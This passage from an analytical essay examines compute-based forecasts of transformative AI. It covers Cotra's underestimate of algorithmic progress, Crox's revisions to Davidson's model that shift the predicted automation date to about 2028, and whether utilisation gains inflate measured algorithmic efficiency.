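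This failure partly supports the critics of fungibility. Cotra took an exchange rate between old and new algorithms from one task and applied it to another, where it did not hold. Because the rate was yearly, the error compounded. GPT-3, the most expensive model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. If a transformative model needed 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, effective compute would reach that level in about 2042 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 2032 if it grew 10.7-fold. By comparison, a tenfold error about hardware would move either date by less than two years.

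The error also made the forecast too late, because each operation achieved much more than expected. Many people doubt FLOP-based forecasts for the opposite reason, that extra operations may achieve less than expected.

#### How much of the change came from growth

Algorithms account for a smaller share of the error in Crox's own calculation than in Alexander's summary. In the original interactive version of Davidson's model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year and physical compute roughly 1.9-fold. In Crox's version, they grew about 12-fold and roughly 4-fold. On these figures, algorithms account for slightly more than half of the error, and physical compute for the rest. Davidson's forecasts of spending and chip prices therefore look less accurate than they do in Alexander's summary.

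Alexander also writes that the model predicts human-level AI in 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's growth rates. Crox in fact made two changes, and their effects on the predicted date of full economic automation were:

| Version of Davidson's model | Date |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox treats 2030 as a rounded overall estimate across several scenarios. Faster growth alone moves the date by about five years, so the lower requirement matters at least as much.

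To get that requirement, Crox started from existing AI systems instead of the brain. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had an effective compute of around 10²⁷ FLOP, relative to 2022 algorithms, and could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1 to 100 per cent takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. This puts full automation at about 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than the original 10³⁶. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the shift formula predicts that this reduction brings the date forward by nine years. In Davidson's more complicated model, the date moved forward by about eight.

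Crox roughly inferred the size of some systems from their prices. If he overestimated the compute of every system by the same factor, the requirement and the starting point would both be too high, and the forecast date would stay the same. The weak points of his method are the 2.5 per cent figure, which he considers uncertain, and the assumption that six more orders of magnitude would be enough. Both concern what effective compute achieves, regardless of which chips supply it.

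### Whether the algorithmic term hides better hardware fit

Networks and chips have become better suited to each other since 2020. Researchers could have included some of that gain in the algorithmic term, depending on how they counted FLOP.

If the estimates used the 6ND rule, a change that keeps the chips busier does not reduce the FLOP count. FlashAttention, for example, raises utilisation, so its benefit is counted as more physical compute. The algorithmic term includes only changes that let a model learn more from each counted operation.

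If researchers estimated a training run's FLOP from the chips it used, they could mistake a better fit between architecture and hardware for algorithmic progress. Suppose an outsider assumes 35 per cent utilisation for a run that reached 50 per cent. The outsider would underestimate the FLOP by 30 per cent and conclude that the algorithms were about 1.4 times as efficient as they really were.

Crediting utilisation gains to algorithms cannot explain Cotra's error, because utilisation has an upper limit. In an extreme case, true utilisation might have risen from 20 to 60 per cent over five years, with researchers crediting the entire threefold gain to algorithms. Algorithmic progress of threefold a year compounds to 243-fold over five years. Removing the utilisation gain leaves 81-fold, or 2.4-fold a year, still far above the 1.3-fold that Cotra expected. But utilisation could not triple again,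 so projecting threefold annual progress forward would be too optimistic.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer, because the usual measurements also include improvements in training data. These improvements have no direct connection with hardware.

Hardware can also contribute indirectly to algorithmic progress when a design's advantage grows with scale. GPUs run transformers faster than LSTMs because transformers process the tokens of a training text in parallel. A comparison at equal FLOP ignores this difference in speed. But that speed made it affordable to train transformers at the scale where they also learn much more per operation than LSTMs. Researchers correctly measure this gain as algorithmic, though the transformer's suitability for GPUs helped produce it.

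Forecasts therefore cannot treat growth in physical compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency as independent. Suppose that half of the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, on a logarithmic scale, comes from methods that become more valuable as training runs grow. If physical compute stopped growing, algorithmic efficiency would then rise by only about 1.7-fold a year. A tenfold increase in effective compute would take 4.2 years, rather than the 2.1 years a forecaster would expect from projecting the algorithmic trend separately.
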